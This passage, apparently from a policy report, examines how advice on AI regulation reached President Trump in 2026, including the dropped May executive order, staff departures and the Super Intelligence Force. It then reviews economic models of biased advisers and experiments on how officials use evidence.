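It is therefore hard to argue that the White House as a whole lacked information. The evidence about Trump himself is mixed. He signed the executive order on 2 June and a national security memorandum four days later. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interpreted them as a more cautious stance after a period in which companies faced relatively few restrictions. Trump is unlikely to have signed them if no warning had reached him. But in September his aides still told the Journal that they could not convince him of the downsides, and a senior official said that he was "interested" in AI but "doesn't use it all the time".

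### The order that Trump dropped in May

The June order was a second attempt. A White House team had spent months negotiating a stronger version and had consulted executives about it. Under that draft, developers would have volunteered their most powerful models for government testing up to 90 days before release. The Office of the National Cyber Director and other agencies would have had 60 days to design the tests, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). The Treasury would have brought AI developers together with operators of critical infrastructure to look for weaknesses. Bessent was worried about AI-led attacks on the banks, which may explain his department's large role.

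OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, broadly supported the draft, while other AI companies wanted to cut the 90 days to 14, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*.

David Sacks, who had given up his post as AI "czar" in March, knew what was in the draft. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had briefed him together with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and the staff secretary, Will Scharf. Sacks indicated that he could accept it. But late on Wednesday 20 May, the night before the signing ceremony, he began to object that the voluntary review could become mandatory in practice and that future administrations could abuse it.

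On Thursday morning Sacks phoned Trump. Sacks had told nobody beforehand, not even his own staff, according to a senior White House official quoted by Politico. Trump called off the ceremony a few hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already travelling to Washington. Wiles and Bessent were surprised and unhappy.

Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. He did not specify which aspects.

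Reports differ on who else called Trump. The Washington Post named Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as well as Sacks. Musk said this was false, that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign, and that he still did not know what the order contained. Meta also said that Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump only afterwards. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, an AFP story, carries both denials. The denials are specific and on the record, while the Post's account is anonymous, so the two men's role remains in doubt. The evidence about Sacks is stronger, because Politico, the Post and later the Journal all reported his call, and the Journal's sources said that Wiles blamed the call.

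Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating on safety voluntarily, according to MundoNow's *Trump frena orden sobre inteligencia artificial tras presión de David Sacks* (2026), a summary of Politico's reporting. That was largely true, because five large developers had testing agreements with the Commerce Department's centre by then, although Meta was not among those announced.

The draft stated that nothing in it authorised mandatory licensing, but Sacks also warned that a later president could delete that sentence and keep the testing system. Events since then give him some support. In October the administration's own task force said incident reporting was no longer voluntary, though it named no penalty.

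Sacks also had support inside the government. One official told Axios that the whole effort was unnecessary and only something "doomers" wanted. A principals' meeting might also have rejected the order, but Bessent could have argued there for protecting the banks, and Kratsios could have explained what the tests involved.

Wiles and Bessent then went back to Trump, and on 2 June he privately signed a slimmer order that allows a review of up to 30 days. *Trump Just Signed a Scaled-Back AI Executive Order* (Ehsan, 2026) quotes a CNBC reporter who called it "a scaled back, slightly weaker version" of what she had expected. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) emphasises how far the administration had moved. Both are accurate, because the order was weaker than the May draft but much stronger than anything Trump had signed on testing before.

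Of the five faults, lateness has the most support here. The team had months to deal with the worry about mandatory review, but Sacks raised it a few hours before the ceremony. Absence is also possible, since Trump may have decided without the staff's reply. It isn't known whether anyone reminded him that morning of the sentence ruling out licensing. There is no evidence that Sacks told him anything false. Trump changed course within 12 days once Wiles and Bessent had made their case, so he didn't simply disregard them.

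The signed order made decisions about AI orderly only briefly. On 12 June the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, said the administration's first priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic" and warned against a system that punishes companies that are out of political favour (R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026)).

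### The plan for an industry-funded standards body

In late summer Trump heard objections to another plan. Demis Hassabis, chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, had been proposing to White House officials that the AI industry pay for a body to set standards and prevent harm. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The firms fund it through fees, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

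The Commerce Department's testing centre is short of money and staff. A body like this could solve that problem, because the companies could easily afford to pay for experts. But inspectors may become lenient towards companies that fund them.

Many executives liked the idea, but Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang worried about who would be chosen to run the body and thought it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each told Trump so in separate conversations and said he preferred the current light-touch approach. Trump did not agree to set up the body, which frustrated some of his officials.

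Some White House officials had heard the case for the plan from Hassabis, but Trump heard the case against it from three men whose companies compete with the three they named. The Journal does not mention anyone who argued for the plan to Trump directly. If nobody did, his information was one-sided, even if everything the three men told him was true and sincere. They had reason to fear the plan, because the leading laboratories could have written standards that suited their own methods. Hassabis also had an interest, since Google might have gained influence from the body.

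The evidence of a fault is weaker than it was in May. The Journal relied entirely on unnamed sources, and nobody has described a finished draft or a scheduled signing. Trump dislikes regulation and might have rejected the plan even if he had been fully briefed.

Part of the idea survived in the accord of 29 September, under which the companies are to write common standards themselves. Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company all have a say in them. Days later Jay Clayton, a former SEC chair, suggested that AI oversight would develop through discussion, as in other industries. He pointed to risk models that financial firms had built with the Federal Reserve and the SEC, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

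### Executives who contradict one another

White House aides complain that AI executives give them mixed messages, including the September calls for a coordinated slowdown. Some companies had told officials for months that a 90-day review was too long, and then others told them that the whole industry should slow down. The executives, in turn, complain that policy starts and stops so often that they cannot tell where it is going.

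Competing companies will inevitably contradict each other to some extent. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone, Meta has been trying to catch up with the leading laboratories, and Anthropic built its reputation on safety. They also sincerely disagree about how dangerous the technology is. The aides want the companies to agree before the White House acts, but a president can decide without a consensus. A good memo would list what each company wants and its reasons.

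Direct calls make such a memo harder to write, because staff may not know what an executive has told the president and so cannot check it. Some of this contact is public. On 14 September Trump said that the only AI regulation the country needed was a "strong and smart president". A few hours later he phoned the All-In Summit, where Huang and Sacks were on stage. Huang took the call, praised the statement and put Trump on speaker.

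Political donations may help donors gain access to the president, but they do not explain his decisions. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have given $25 million to Trump and organisations affiliated with him, and Altman has attended several of Trump's fundraisers. Trump still dropped an order that OpenAI broadly supported. Huang, who has had more success arguing for light regulation, has donated money for the new White House ballroom.

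### Who held the AI posts

Many of the people who handled AI for Trump in the spring had left by late November. CBS News' *Trump installs Stephen Miller as White House chief of staff* (2026) gives the dates for Wiles and her successor. The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Official Abruptly Ditches White House* reports that Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, left.

| Person | Post | Period |
|---|---|---|
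| David Sacks | AI and crypto "czar" | January 2025 to March 2026 |
| | Co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology | Since March 2026 |
| Sriram Krishnan | Senior White House policy adviser on AI | 2025 to June 2026 |
| Thomas Lind | Head of policy and senior adviser to the national cyber director | Until June 2026, then OpenAI |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | August 2025 to November 2026 |
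| Kirsten Davies | Acting national cyber director | Since November 2026 |
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Since 3 August 2026 |
| | Head of the Super Intelligence Force | Since 4 October 2026 |
| Emil Michael | Vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, while technology chief at the Defense Department | Since October 2026 |
| Susie Wiles | Chief of staff | January 2025 to 6 November 2026 |
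| Stephen Miller | Chief of staff | Since 9 November 2026 |

Lind left the same month Trump signed the order, which his former office then had to carry out. He took his knowledge of the government's plans to OpenAI, one of the companies the order was about. There is no sign that he misused it, and employing people who understand how officials work may help OpenAI deal better with the government.

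Cairncross's departure became public on 19 November, and reports differ on whether he resigned or was fired. The National's *US cyber director who called Iran a ‘perpetual bad cyber actor’ departs* (2026) reported that he had resigned. Two sources told Axios that he did not want to serve another two years and hoped to give the White House time to get a successor through the Senate before Democrats took control in January. Reuters reported that Trump had fired him, according to Hindustan Times' *Kirsten Davies set to replace Sean Cairncross as national cyber director*. The Journal's source also said he was fired, and that this was one of Miller's first tasks as chief of staff. Cairncross said only that serving had been the honour of a lifetime.

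The next day, Trump told a press conference that Cairncross had left because Trump didn't think he was good enough, according to Mediafax's *Nu era suficient de bun*. Cairncross was therefore most likely dismissed, though the Axios version could also be partly true if he was already planning to leave.

The stated reason for the dismissal was his lack of credentials, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, which carries the Journal's report. But Dark Reading's *President Trump to Nominate Former RNC Official as National Cyber Director* pointed out that lack in early 2025, and senators raised it before they confirmed him. It therefore cannot explain why he lost the job in November. That month, Miller had replaced Wiles, and a wave of outages had hit banks, airlines and federal agencies, which put the White House under pressure to act.

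Cairncross had also clashed with colleagues and people in the industry over how to increase oversight of AI models. None of the accounts gives this as the reason he was removed, but his removal affects the advice Trump gets, because Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross had often pressed for more scrutiny and two of the three were gone within two weeks.

Davies knows far more about computer security than Cairncross did when he started. She ran information security at Unilever and Estée Lauder and held other technology and security jobs at Siemens, Hewlett-Packard and Barclays Africa. But she did not help lead the response to Mythos, and she needs Senate approval to keep the post permanently. The change also unsettled the testing centre, because Cairncross lost his job about five weeks after news emerged of a plan for the centre's senior officials to report to him and Kratsios.

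### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post on 4 October, not in Executive Order 14434, which he had signed five days earlier. That order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in documents where the law allows it, as STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) explains.

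The task force's charter directs it to review the risks of AI and the government's existing channels for reporting hacks and other incidents, and to recommend improvements "under existing authorities", in the words of the Hindustan Times summary. Trump has not specified any powers for the task force itself. A president can bring his officials together without a statute or a formal order, but the group can act only through powers its members already hold. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue an AI company that deceives its customers, but the task force cannot.

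Clayton leads it with three vice chairs: Michael, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Besides Vance and Bessent, the members named in October included Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Wiles and her deputy Richard Walters. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice take part from outside. Clayton was still in charge on 28 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Accuracy in language*.

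None of the four leaders comes from AI research. Clayton has an engineering degree and helped set up his law firm's cybersecurity practice, but he made his career as a corporate lawyer, regulator and prosecutor. Ferguson is also a lawyer. Michael was chief business officer at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Krishnan came from the same firm, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen sits on the president's science council. Clayton has defended the team's "diverse skill sets". Its members know how to investigate companies, buy technology and hire people, all of which the government will need to do.

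They will have to get their technical knowledge from others. The task force will not be a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. No technical staff has been announced for it. Clayton can call on the intelligence agencies, which run classified tests of AI models. Kupor's office may eventually be able to supply people, because the June order directed it to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the United States Tech Force programme, according to the White House text.

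The group's leaders already have a view on how to manage the risks. Officials told the Journal that the group would leave this mainly to the industry. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton said the day before Trump announced the group. He argues that a country in the lead can deal better with dangers from its adversaries. That may be true of cyberattacks by China, but being first does little to protect against a danger that arises inside an American laboratory, as one did in July.

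So far the task force has produced meetings and deadlines. In October it decided to commission a report on risks from the science council, and in November it discussed how companies should report incidents. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the September accord and set dates for carrying it out. The companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committees is softer, as each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the same date, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

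The task force could prevent a repeat of May if every adviser had to raise objections there. It brings most of the relevant principals together, and Sacks would have to make his case in front of Bessent. But it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and nothing stops a member or an executive from phoning the president the night before he acts on its recommendations. In May, Wiles and Bessent brought the order back to Trump after such a call. Wiles now works for Trump's political operation, and Miller has replaced her as chief of staff.

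## How an adviser's interests distort what is passed on

The investors and executives who phoned Trump about AI in 2026 may have believed what they told him, but they had businesses to protect. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much a decision-maker can learn from such advisers. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of this work into two families of models. In one, the adviser can withhold facts but cannot lie, because the decision-maker can verify what he says. In the other, he can say anything without penalty, which economists call cheap talk. An executive's forecast of what next year's models will do is close to cheap talk, while the server logs from a break-in are closer to verifiable evidence.

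### Why only rough grades survive

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an adviser can communicate through cheap talk. Jiang (2025) solves a simple version of their model in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University. Suppose the risk from a new AI model lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows the exact value. The official chooses a response from 0 (leave the developer alone) to 1 (stop the project) and wants it to equal the risk. The adviser wants a response that differs from the official's ideal by a fixed amount, b, and the official knows b. Each loses the square of the distance between the response and his own ideal.

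Suppose b = 0.1 and the adviser wants less intervention. When the risk is 0.6, the official wants a response of 0.6 and the adviser wants 0.5. If the official believed every number he heard, the adviser would report 0.5. An official who expected this would add 0.1 back, so the adviser would subtract 0.2. As each kept adjusting to the other, exact numbers would soon tell the official nothing about the risk.

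Rough grades are more reliable, because a false grade changes the response by a large amount, often more than the adviser wants. Suppose he can say only "low" or "high", and the official first takes these to mean below and above 0.5. The official then responds at the middle of each range, 0.25 or 0.75. An adviser who sees a risk of 0.55 wants a response of 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, so he says "low". He does the same for every risk up to 0.6. Once the official realises this, he responds at 0.3 or 0.8, and the adviser then says "low" up to 0.65. Each further round moves the boundary half as far as the one before, and it settles at 0.7.

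"Low" now covers every risk from 0 to 0.7, and the official responds at 0.35. "High" covers the rest, and he responds at 0.85. At a risk of exactly 0.7, the adviser wants a response of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both 0.35 and 0.85, so he does not care which word he uses. He prefers "low" below 0.7 and "high" above it. Neither man can do better by changing his behaviour alone, which economists call an equilibrium.

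The pattern is reversed for an adviser who wants more intervention. He says "high" for every risk above 0.3, and the official responds with 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When the risk is 0.3, this adviser wants a response of 0.4, which is again 0.25 away from both of the official's responses.

A third grade is impossible when b = 0.1. The adviser must be indifferent at every boundary between grades, and Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, from a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows that for an adviser who wants more intervention the boundaries must follow the rule

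aₙ₊₁ = 2aₙ − aₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each grade is therefore wider than the one below it by 4b. If the narrowest grade has width w, then N grades together have width Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, N grades are possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. With b = 0.1, this expression is 0.4 for two grades and 1.2 for three, so at most two grades are possible. With b = 0.25, it is 1 for two grades, which leaves the narrower grade with no width. The adviser then says the same thing whatever he knows, and the official ignores him and responds at 0.5.

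Jiang's formula for the official's remaining loss shows how quickly advice loses its value as interests diverge.

| Gap between the two ideals (b) | Most grades possible | Share of the official's expected loss that advice removes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

These are the best results the two can reach, but there is always another equilibrium in which the adviser says nothing informative and the official ignores him. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both would choose the equilibrium with the most grades if they had to choose before the adviser learned the risk. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such graded equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

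In this model, the official's responses are right on average. With b = 0.1, they average 0.5, the same as the risks. But the adviser's slant deprives him of detail, so he cannot tell a risk of 0.1 from one of 0.65. A more trusting official, who still took "low" to mean below 0.5, would be misled about the risk and respond too weakly by 0.05 on average.

A warning from an adviser who wants less intervention is also more informative than a reassurance. When he says "high", the official learns that the risk is in the top 30 percent of the range, but "low" rules out only that top 30 percent.

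The adviser loses as well, because his expected loss would fall from about 0.041 to 0.01 if he could commit in advance to reporting the exact risk. An AI company could therefore gain from a rule that forced it to disclose its test results, as long as it accepted the rule before it knew the results.

There is also an argument here for the administration's preference for leaving AI safety mainly to the industry. With b = 0.1, an official who let the adviser decide would lose 0.01, compared with 0.031 if he asked for advice and decided himself, because the adviser would use everything he knows and the decision would be off by only 0.1. But when the gap is as large as b = 0.3, the official does better by ignoring the adviser and responding at 0.5 than by letting him decide.

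### How well cheap talk describes advice on AI

The model assumes that the adviser knows the exact risk. Nobody knows the exact risk that an AI system will escape control, but the risk in the model can stand for the adviser's best estimate instead. This change makes the result worse for the official. Suppose the evidence is so thin that the adviser's estimate always falls between 0.4 and 0.6. A gap of 0.1 is then half the width of the whole range, twice what it takes to make his advice uninformative. A small conflict of interest that does little harm when the adviser has good data can destroy the value of his advice when he is mostly guessing. By this reasoning, officials can learn more from an interested party about hacking, where there are many test results, than about loss of control.

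The official must also know which way the adviser leans, and people in the AI debate disagree about that. Jeffrey Sachs believes that Anthropic's chief executive speaks against his own interests when he warns of a dangerous model. If so, a rating of "high" can be strong evidence of risk. Vance suspects that large companies gain from regulation. If he is right, a company would rate most risks "high" anyway, and the rating can be almost no evidence. The official can't tell from the warning's wording which case applies.

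Advice can be useful even when the adviser's motives are uncertain. Jiang describes a model by Morgan and Stocken (2003) in which some stock analysts share investors' interests, others have reason to push a share price up, and investors cannot tell which are which. Bad news can still be credible, because the self-interested analysts would not want to spread it, but good news cannot.

Another assumption is that risk has a single dimension. Officials have to consider several dangers at once, which can help them get truthful advice. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, each worth between 0 and 1 to a buyer who can afford only one. The seller wants a sale and does not care which good it is. The buyer learns nothing when the seller praises both goods, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. If he truthfully says which one is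 better, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds, and the buyer is better off too.

A company that opposes all regulation may still say honestly whether its model is more dangerous in the hands of a hacker or of someone making a biological weapon. Its answer is reliable only if it expects either answer to cause it about the same trouble. If rules on hacking would hurt it more than rules on biology, it will say the biological risk is greater. Wolitzky doubts that equilibria with this kind of honesty are robust for a similar reason, since a sender's slight preference for one answer could determine what he says.

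Finally, lying to federal officials can be a crime, and an executive who misleads the White House may lose access to it. These risks discourage false statements about things someone might later check, such as the date of an incident. They do little to discourage misleading predictions about the next decade, because the adviser can always say he believed them.

### When silence gives a company away

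If the official can verify what a company shows him, he may learn everything it knows without compelling it to speak. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) was one of the two papers that introduced this kind of model. Suppose testers grade the danger of each AI model from 1 (safest) to 5, all grades are equally common, and each company knows its model's grade. The company wants to look safe, and it can either show the official a certificate of the grade, which it cannot forge, or keep quiet.

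If the official took silence to mean an average grade of 3, every company with a 1 or a 2 would show its certificate. The silent companies would then have grades of 3, 4 or 5, with an average of 4, so those with a 3 would gain by showing theirs. The average would then rise to 4.5, and the companies with a 4 would do the same. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends when only the companies with the most dangerous models, graded 5, stay silent, so the official can infer their grade.

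In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that an official may not need competing informants to get this result. He must, however, know which facts matter and what the parties want, and draw the right conclusions from what they leave out. If he is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition is not generally enough. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for much of what he lacks, because each side has reason to show him what the other would like to hide.

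An official can sometimes infer bad news from an AI company's silence. He knows that leading developers test their models for hacking ability, so a system card without those results should make him suspicious. But he could not have inferred anything from OpenAI's silence about its early warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, because he did not know there was anything to report. A company can also avoid having anything to hide by not running a test.

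Some companies stay silent for innocent reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or fear of lawsuits. Once officials accept this, companies with bad results can stay silent without revealing that their results are bad.

Companies can rarely prove that a model is safe, because a test shows only the minimum it can do. Unravelling starts when the safest developers present proof of safety. If even the safest developer cannot do so convincingly, its silence looks the same as everyone else's. Verifiable evidence about AI therefore favours people who want to show that a danger exists. Someone who claims that a released model can break into a particular kind of system, and who has access to the model, should be able to demonstrate it, and officials have good reason to ask for a demonstration.

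### When a second adviser helps

Officials often try to correct for one adviser's interests by asking another. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied a decision-maker who consults two biased experts in turn, both of whom know the truth exactly. Consulting both is never better than consulting one of them if they lean the same way, but it always helps if they lean in opposite directions. Even then, a single round never reveals the whole truth, though the decision-maker may learn everything from a longer debate in which the experts can rebut each other.

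When a risk falls on the boundary between two grades, an adviser who wants less intervention would like to give it the lower one. A colleague who also wants less intervention has no reason to correct him, but someone who wants more does.

In a simplified example with the earlier numbers, two advisers report at the same time, each with a gap of 0.1. One wants less intervention than the official, and the other wants more. The first decides whether to call a risk high, and the second whether to call it low. Any risk that neither flags counts as medium. The boundaries settle at 0.2 and 0.8, and the official responds at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9. The upper boundary is 0.8 because at that risk the first adviser wants a response of 0.7, which is 0.2 away from both 0.5 and 0.9. Advice from both removes 77 percent of the official's expected loss, compared with 63 percent from either adviser alone.

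Trump spoke with Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang about an industry-funded standards body, which all three opposed. They probably did not all know the same things. Huang knows who is buying chips, and Zuckerberg knows what it takes to train a model, so each could have told Trump something the others did not know. If their knowledge had been identical, he could have learned little more from all three than from one of them.

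*A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* models two experts who each know only part of the truth. Each proposes a decision, and the principal adopts one of the proposals. The principal prefers two experts with equal biases to two with opposite ones, and a second expert can be useful even if he is more biased than the first. An official who asks for facts should look for advisers with opposing biases, but one who only chooses between finished proposals may do better with advisers biased in the same direction.

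Wolitzky describes a harsher method, which he calls "shooting the senders". The official asks two advisers separately and threatens to do something both would hate if their answers differ. Each then tells the truth because he expects the other to. Wolitzky notes that the assumption behind this is not necessarily realistic. It would fail badly for AI, where honest experts often disagree, and the official would repeatedly have to punish advisers who had done nothing wrong.

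Krishna and Morgan also assume that the decision-maker knows how each expert leans. *The (Human) Sampler's Curses*, by Thordal-Le Quement, drops this assumption. In its model, some experts are unbiased and others always want the strongest possible action, but the decision-maker cannot tell which are which. Each consultation takes effort, and he can stop whenever he likes. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to keep him from asking anyone else. As a result, he can end up worse off when more experts are available, when they are more trustworthy on average, or when consulting them becomes easier. An adviser who sounds moderate may therefore be trying to stop a president from seeking other advice.

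### Why subordinates agree with the boss

An adviser with no stake in AI can still distort his report to please its reader. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traced this to a problem that any employer faces. As Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains, a boss wants an employee to work hard at estimating something, but will never learn the true answer. He has only a rough estimate of his own, so he can judge the employee's work only by how close it comes to that estimate.

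Judging an employee by whether his report matches the boss's opinion works well as long as he does not know that opinion. Suppose an analyst tests an AI model and puts the risk at 0.7. Because the boss is estimating the same risk, 0.7 is also a reasonable guess at the boss's figure, and careful work makes a match more likely. But if the analyst hears that the boss believes the risk is about 0.3, he does better to report a number lower than 0.7. If he is certain of the boss's figure, he will report 0.3 and need not run the test. A boss who forgets this will take the report as independent support for his opinion, when it largely repeats what he already believed.

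Prendergast found that an employer may do best to give up performance pay, accepting less effort from workers in return for honesty. He also found that workers' wish to agree with their bosses leads bosses to make more decisions themselves.

The theory fits the White House in some respects. Trump has stated his opinion of AI risk publicly, so his staff do not have to guess it. He can also dismiss them for any reason he likes. Having officials from the testing centre report to the White House makes the problem worse, because they will know better which findings are welcome.

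The theory applies less well to test results, because another team can repeat the test and expose a report distorted to please a superior. No one can run such a check on a forecast of whether AI will escape human control within ten years, so the pressure to agree should be greatest on subjects with the least evidence.

Senior officials did not all behave as Prendergast's theory predicts. Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross kept pressing Trump for more scrutiny, although they knew that he disliked regulation. People at that level have reputations outside government and other jobs to go to, which a junior analyst may lack. Cairncross's departure, whatever the reason for it, may make other staff less frank.

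### Bias and honest error

An adviser's opinions can match his interests without being caused by them. David Sacks invests in AI companies and thinks the dangers are exaggerated, while Evan Hubinger works on AI safety at Anthropic and thinks extinction is a real possibility. Each man's opinion suits his work, but the opinion may have come first. People who expect AI to do great good are more likely to invest in it, and people who fear it are more likely to work on making it safe, so we would expect interests and opinions to be linked even if everyone were sincere.

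An official benefits from distinguishing honest error from slant, because they need different treatment. If four advisers make independent errors that are typically about 0.2 in size, the average of their estimates will typically be off by only about 0.1. If all four instead shade their estimates by 0.1 in the same direction, the average will be off by 0.1, and it would still be off by 0.1 with a hundred such advisers. Consulting more advisers therefore reduces independent errors but not a shared slant, and it does little about honest errors with a common source, such as a misleading test that all the experts have read about.

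Advice that goes against an adviser's own interests is less likely to have been distorted by them. RAND found that a language model gave people planning biological attacks no significant advantage. Its funder would not have wanted that result, so the funding is unlikely to explain it, although RAND could still have made an honest mistake.

Many disputes about AI involve both bias and honest disagreement. DeepSeek and the Commerce Department's centre each had an interest in their own estimate of how far V4 Pro lagged behind American models, but they also used different tests, and experts with no stake could disagree about which tests measure ability best. An official can have someone else run both sets of tests to find out how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. An official cannot check Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction this way, and can only ask what evidence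 it is based on and which of that evidence a sceptic would accept.

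## How officials take in evidence

An official can get accurate advice from someone with nothing to gain and still not act on it. Economists and political scientists have studied this by giving evidence to real officials and recording what they believed or did afterwards. The experiments mostly concern everyday matters such as tax bills and schools.

### Whether information changes policy

Brazilian mayors resemble presidents in that voters elect them directly and they have wide power over policy in their areas. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 of these mayors who attended a convention in 2016. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers. A local instructor explained the letters and presented six studies of how well they worked. The other 937 received no invitation.

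Interviewers who did not know which group a town belonged to phoned its officials 15 to 24 months later. In the control group, 32 percent reported using reminders. Attending the session raised this share by about 10 percentage points, but only 38 percent of the invited mayors attended, so an invitation raised it by about 4 points. The estimate is imprecise: the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of attending runs from about zero to 21 points. Tax officials' answers showed much the same effect as the mayors' answers, which makes it less likely that the mayors were just trying to please the interviewers.

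It is less certain that the research itself persuaded them. Some mayors may only have learned that such letters exist, and Hjort and colleagues concede that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. The researchers also chose a measure that is cheap, easy to carry out and not obviously controversial.

American cities had even better evidence and often did not use it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies psychology to public services. Most trials tested a new kind of letter or email, and the rest tested a change to an existing one, such as a simpler demand for an unpaid traffic fine. City staff had helped design the messages, and the results came from their own residents. Two to six years later, the cities were using the tested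 messages from 27 percent of the trials.

| Trials compared | Share adopted |
|---|---|
| Clear improvement (statistically significant) | 30% |
| Improvement that could be due to chance | 25% |
| Worse result than before | 25% |
| Effect in the largest third / the smallest third | 38% / 17% |
| City's contact person still employed there / gone | 33% / 19% |
| Change to an existing letter or email / a new one | 67% / 12% |

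Cities adopted changes that had made things worse almost as often as changes that had clearly worked. They adopted the largest improvements more often than the smallest, but that difference could be due to chance. Whether the city had already been sending the letter mattered far more. It made a difference of 55 percentage points, while researchers and practitioners who predicted the results expected 11.

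DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter has staff and a routine for it and only has to change the wording, while a new letter goes out again only if someone decides to send it. The gap was similar for online messages and also appears within individual cities, so neither postage nor the quality of a city's administration explains it. But only 21 trials involved existing letters, and the researchers could not choose at random which trials did, so the two groups may differ in some hidden way. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, priority from decision-makers was a leading answer, and stronger evidence was among the least helpful.

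The Brazilian results may follow the same pattern. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data and estimated that evidence was more likely to have persuaded municipalities where some kind of reminder already went out, though they note that another model could also explain this.

### Evidence that contradicts an official's politics

An official's preference for public or private services can affect how he reads a table of figures. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, tested this on 954 Danish city councillors, 39 percent of those they invited. The researchers first asked the councillors which kind of provider they favoured. Later they showed some of the councillors made-up results for two schools and asked which performed better. The first school had 107 satisfied parents and 32 dissatisfied ones, and the second had 47 and 9. The first had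 more satisfied parents, but the second performed better, with 84 percent of parents satisfied compared with 77 percent.

When the schools were labelled only "A" and "B", about three quarters of the councillors chose correctly, and their politics made no significant difference. Other councillors saw the same figures with the schools labelled "public" and "private". In this experiment and a similar one about road maintenance, 84 to 98 percent answered correctly when the figures fully matched their views, compared with 38 to 61 percent when the figures contradicted their views most strongly. The effect of prior views was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons.

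A further experiment gave councillors one, three or five lines of results about patients' recovery, all favouring the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and opponents grew from 28 points with one line to 50 with five. Most of the growth came from councillors who liked the conclusion and got better at identifying it, while those who disliked it improved little or not at all. The widening was statistically significant in only part of the data, so the safer conclusion is that extra evidence did not narrow the gap.

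The question asked councillors to judge by the table alone, so even those who knew many private schools should have set that knowledge aside. Some councillors may have used the question to express an opinion, since their answers had no consequences, and they might read real figures more carefully. Ordinary Danes made similar mistakes, so the problem isn't limited to politicians. However, *Biased by Design?*, a summary of later research, reports that politicians are more resistant than voters to attempts to reduce such biases.

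In an experiment in Brazil, Hjort and colleagues asked 764 municipal officials to estimate how much an early-childhood programme would raise test scores. The officials could then learn what a real study had found by giving up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and on average they were willing to give up tickets worth about $36. Those who saw the result moved their estimates about a third of the way towards it on average, though about a quarter did not change theirs at all. The officials did not favour results that supported their earlier opinion.

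The results may differ because outsourcing is a long-running political dispute in Denmark and an early-childhood programme is probably less partisan. The Brazilians also read the finding as a single number, while the Danes had to work it out from a table, which gave their preferences more chance to affect their reading of it. If that difference in format matters, an adviser with unwelcome news should state the conclusion before showing the data.

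### How far an official should move

An official who barely reacts to new evidence may be reasoning correctly. In the standard Bayesian model, a person combines what he believed before with what a study found:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study's result − old estimate)

k = variance of his old belief / (variance of his old belief + variance of the study's result)

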